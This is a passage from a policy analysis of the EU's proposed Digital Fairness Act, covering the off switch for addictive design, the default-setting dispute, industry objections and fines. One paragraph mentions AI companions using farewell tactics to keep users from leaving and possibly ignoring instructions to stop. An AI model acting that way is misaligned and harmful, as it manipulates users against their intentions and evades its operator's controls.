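Article 27 eases traders' duties to provide information when both sides of a sale are automated. This is reasonable in principle, since no human is there to read the information at that moment. But on the third setting it could mean that nobody ever reads the terms, so the buyer should at least be able to look them up afterwards.

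### Article 17: an off switch for compulsive features

According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the EU KIDS Act, a children's safety bill the Commission published in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the proposal covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss one.

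Adults would be able to switch these features off. The KIDS Act goes further for minors, with restrictions on addictive design and safeguards against AI designs likely to create emotional dependence. It covers AI companions and general chatbots as well as social media.

An off switch for autoplay is simple, because the next video either starts or doesn't. A switch that stops an AI companion from trying to keep users from leaving would be harder to build. If "certain AI interactions" include farewell tactics, the company might add an instruction to let people leave, but the model wouldn't necessarily follow it every time. The switch could then have as little effect as YouTube's "Not interested" button. An inspector could test it by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' audit with these tactics switched off.

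Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness. An obvious target would be a company that turned autoplay back on each time the user reopened the app, as Meta did with its profiled feed. It could also cover a new trick that isn't on the blacklist, such as an off switch that also hides the user's saved videos.

### Should the features start switched off?

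The main dispute is over whether attention-maximising features should be off by default for all users. The Commission considered requiring companies to do this. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, the Commission rejected the option in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

*Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, said addictive design can harm adults too, but that many adults like some of the features, such as streaks for exercise or language learning. The Commission therefore wants to give people the choice, and Virkkunen said the option must be "very visible".

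Domínguez de Olazábal objects that this leaves people to protect themselves against designs that companies deliberately test and profit from. People can enjoy a service without wanting its owner to keep looking for ways to hold them there longer than they intended. Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred features that consumers have to switch on. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure excludes everyone who opposed action and people who answer consultations are rarely typical.

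Virkkunen's example doesn't settle the matter either, because someone who likes streaks could switch them on in a few seconds. The worry about business models is more revealing, because companies would lose little if most people wanted the features enough to turn them on. But some people who like a feature would never turn it on, so a large drop in use wouldn't prove that nobody wanted it.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 users want autoplay, 700 don't, and one in five people with the wrong setting changes it. If autoplay starts on, 560 people are left with a setting they don't want, compared with 240 if it starts off. With these assumptions, the better default is the one that most users want, which may well be different for language streaks and for endless scrolling.

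Companies also have good reason to remind people to turn autoplay on, but no reason to remind them to turn it off. If reminders led half of the people who wanted autoplay to switch it on, while still only one in five of those who didn't want it switched it off, having it on by default would be better only if more than about 62% of users wanted it. The reminders could also lead people to turn on a feature they don't want, which would make having it off by default less protective.

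Domínguez de Olazábal argues that companies turned cookie consent into an obstacle course, and that people's frustration then became an argument against privacy law. Frustration with inconvenient off switches could likewise become an argument against the new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in Parliament, also fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that makes people accept or reject addictive features whenever they visit a website or app.

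The comparison with cookie banners suggests that apps would show similar prompts if autoplay had to start switched off. EU law requires consent for most tracking cookies, so they are meant to start off, and websites use banners to get people to turn them on. An off switch in a settings menu would need no banner, though it would be easier to overlook.

EDRi's better argument is that companies will make any control tiresome to use if that benefits them, whatever the default. The blacklist would help because it bans complicated refusals and repeated attempts to reverse a decision. Under either rule, people would still have to set the same preference in 30 apps. A single setting in the phone's operating system, which every app had to follow, would reduce that work under either default.

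Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether some of the features in Article 17 might already be unlawful under the general ban in Article 10, even with an off switch. If the text doesn't settle this, a company could cite the switch as a defence, but a menu option to hide the weeping mascot shouldn't make it lawful.

### Objections from industry and academics

ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, rejects the category of addictive design altogether. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also classify books and television as addictive.

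This is a good objection to the name, but it is a weak argument against the off switch because people can want autoplay off without having a diagnosis, just as they can with notifications. The vagueness matters more because the Commission could add further features through delegated acts, and the word "excessive" does little to limit which ones it might choose.

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, instead objects that the proposal duplicates existing law despite the Commission's promise to cut red tape (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Before the proposal came out, CCIA had called for better enforcement of existing rules. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law already prohibits deceptive design in many cases, but points out that such design has spread anyway. Regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case, which the blacklist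 would make unnecessary for ten patterns. The overlap between Article 10 and the Digital Services Act is harder to defend, and EDRi too wants the relationship between them clarified.

Sibony and colleagues call the title "Digital Fairness Act" a misnomer because the Act would also govern unfair selling offline. They would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". A shopkeeper could reasonably assume that a digital fairness law does not apply to them.

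Commentators also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. Authorities can judge a practice by its effect on vulnerable people instead of the average consumer. The proposal would extend vulnerability beyond age, disability and credulity to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is dissatisfied with the new test and argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. A lonely person who talks to a companion app every night might be easy to keep online, but their loneliness might not be grave enough to meet the test.

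### Fines and the legislative process

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread cross-border infringements. It can enforce only rules that apply directly, which is one reason for replacing the directive. For cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. If a company had a turnover of €10 billion worldwide and €500 million in those countries, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million, while a national maximum could be as low as €20 million.

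Neither Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on the proposal, though both had asked for action in general terms. Parliament called for legislation against addictive design in 2023, and in February 2026 the Council recognised a need to close gaps in the rules.

Some members of Parliament have already criticised the off switch. The Social Democrat Katarina Barley wants the features to be off by default, and says it isn't enough to make users responsible for disabling them. Two days before the proposal came out, Van Sparrentak told Parliament's consumer protection committee that technology companies had wanted this approach, and warned of a "historic mistake". These are the views of individual members, and the governments in the Council may disagree.

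The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this a short time to redesign so many interfaces. Morrison Foerster doesn't expect the EU to adopt the KIDS Act before 2028. If the Digital Fairness Act takes as long, users will have no legal right to its off switch or three agent settings until 2029 at the earliest.
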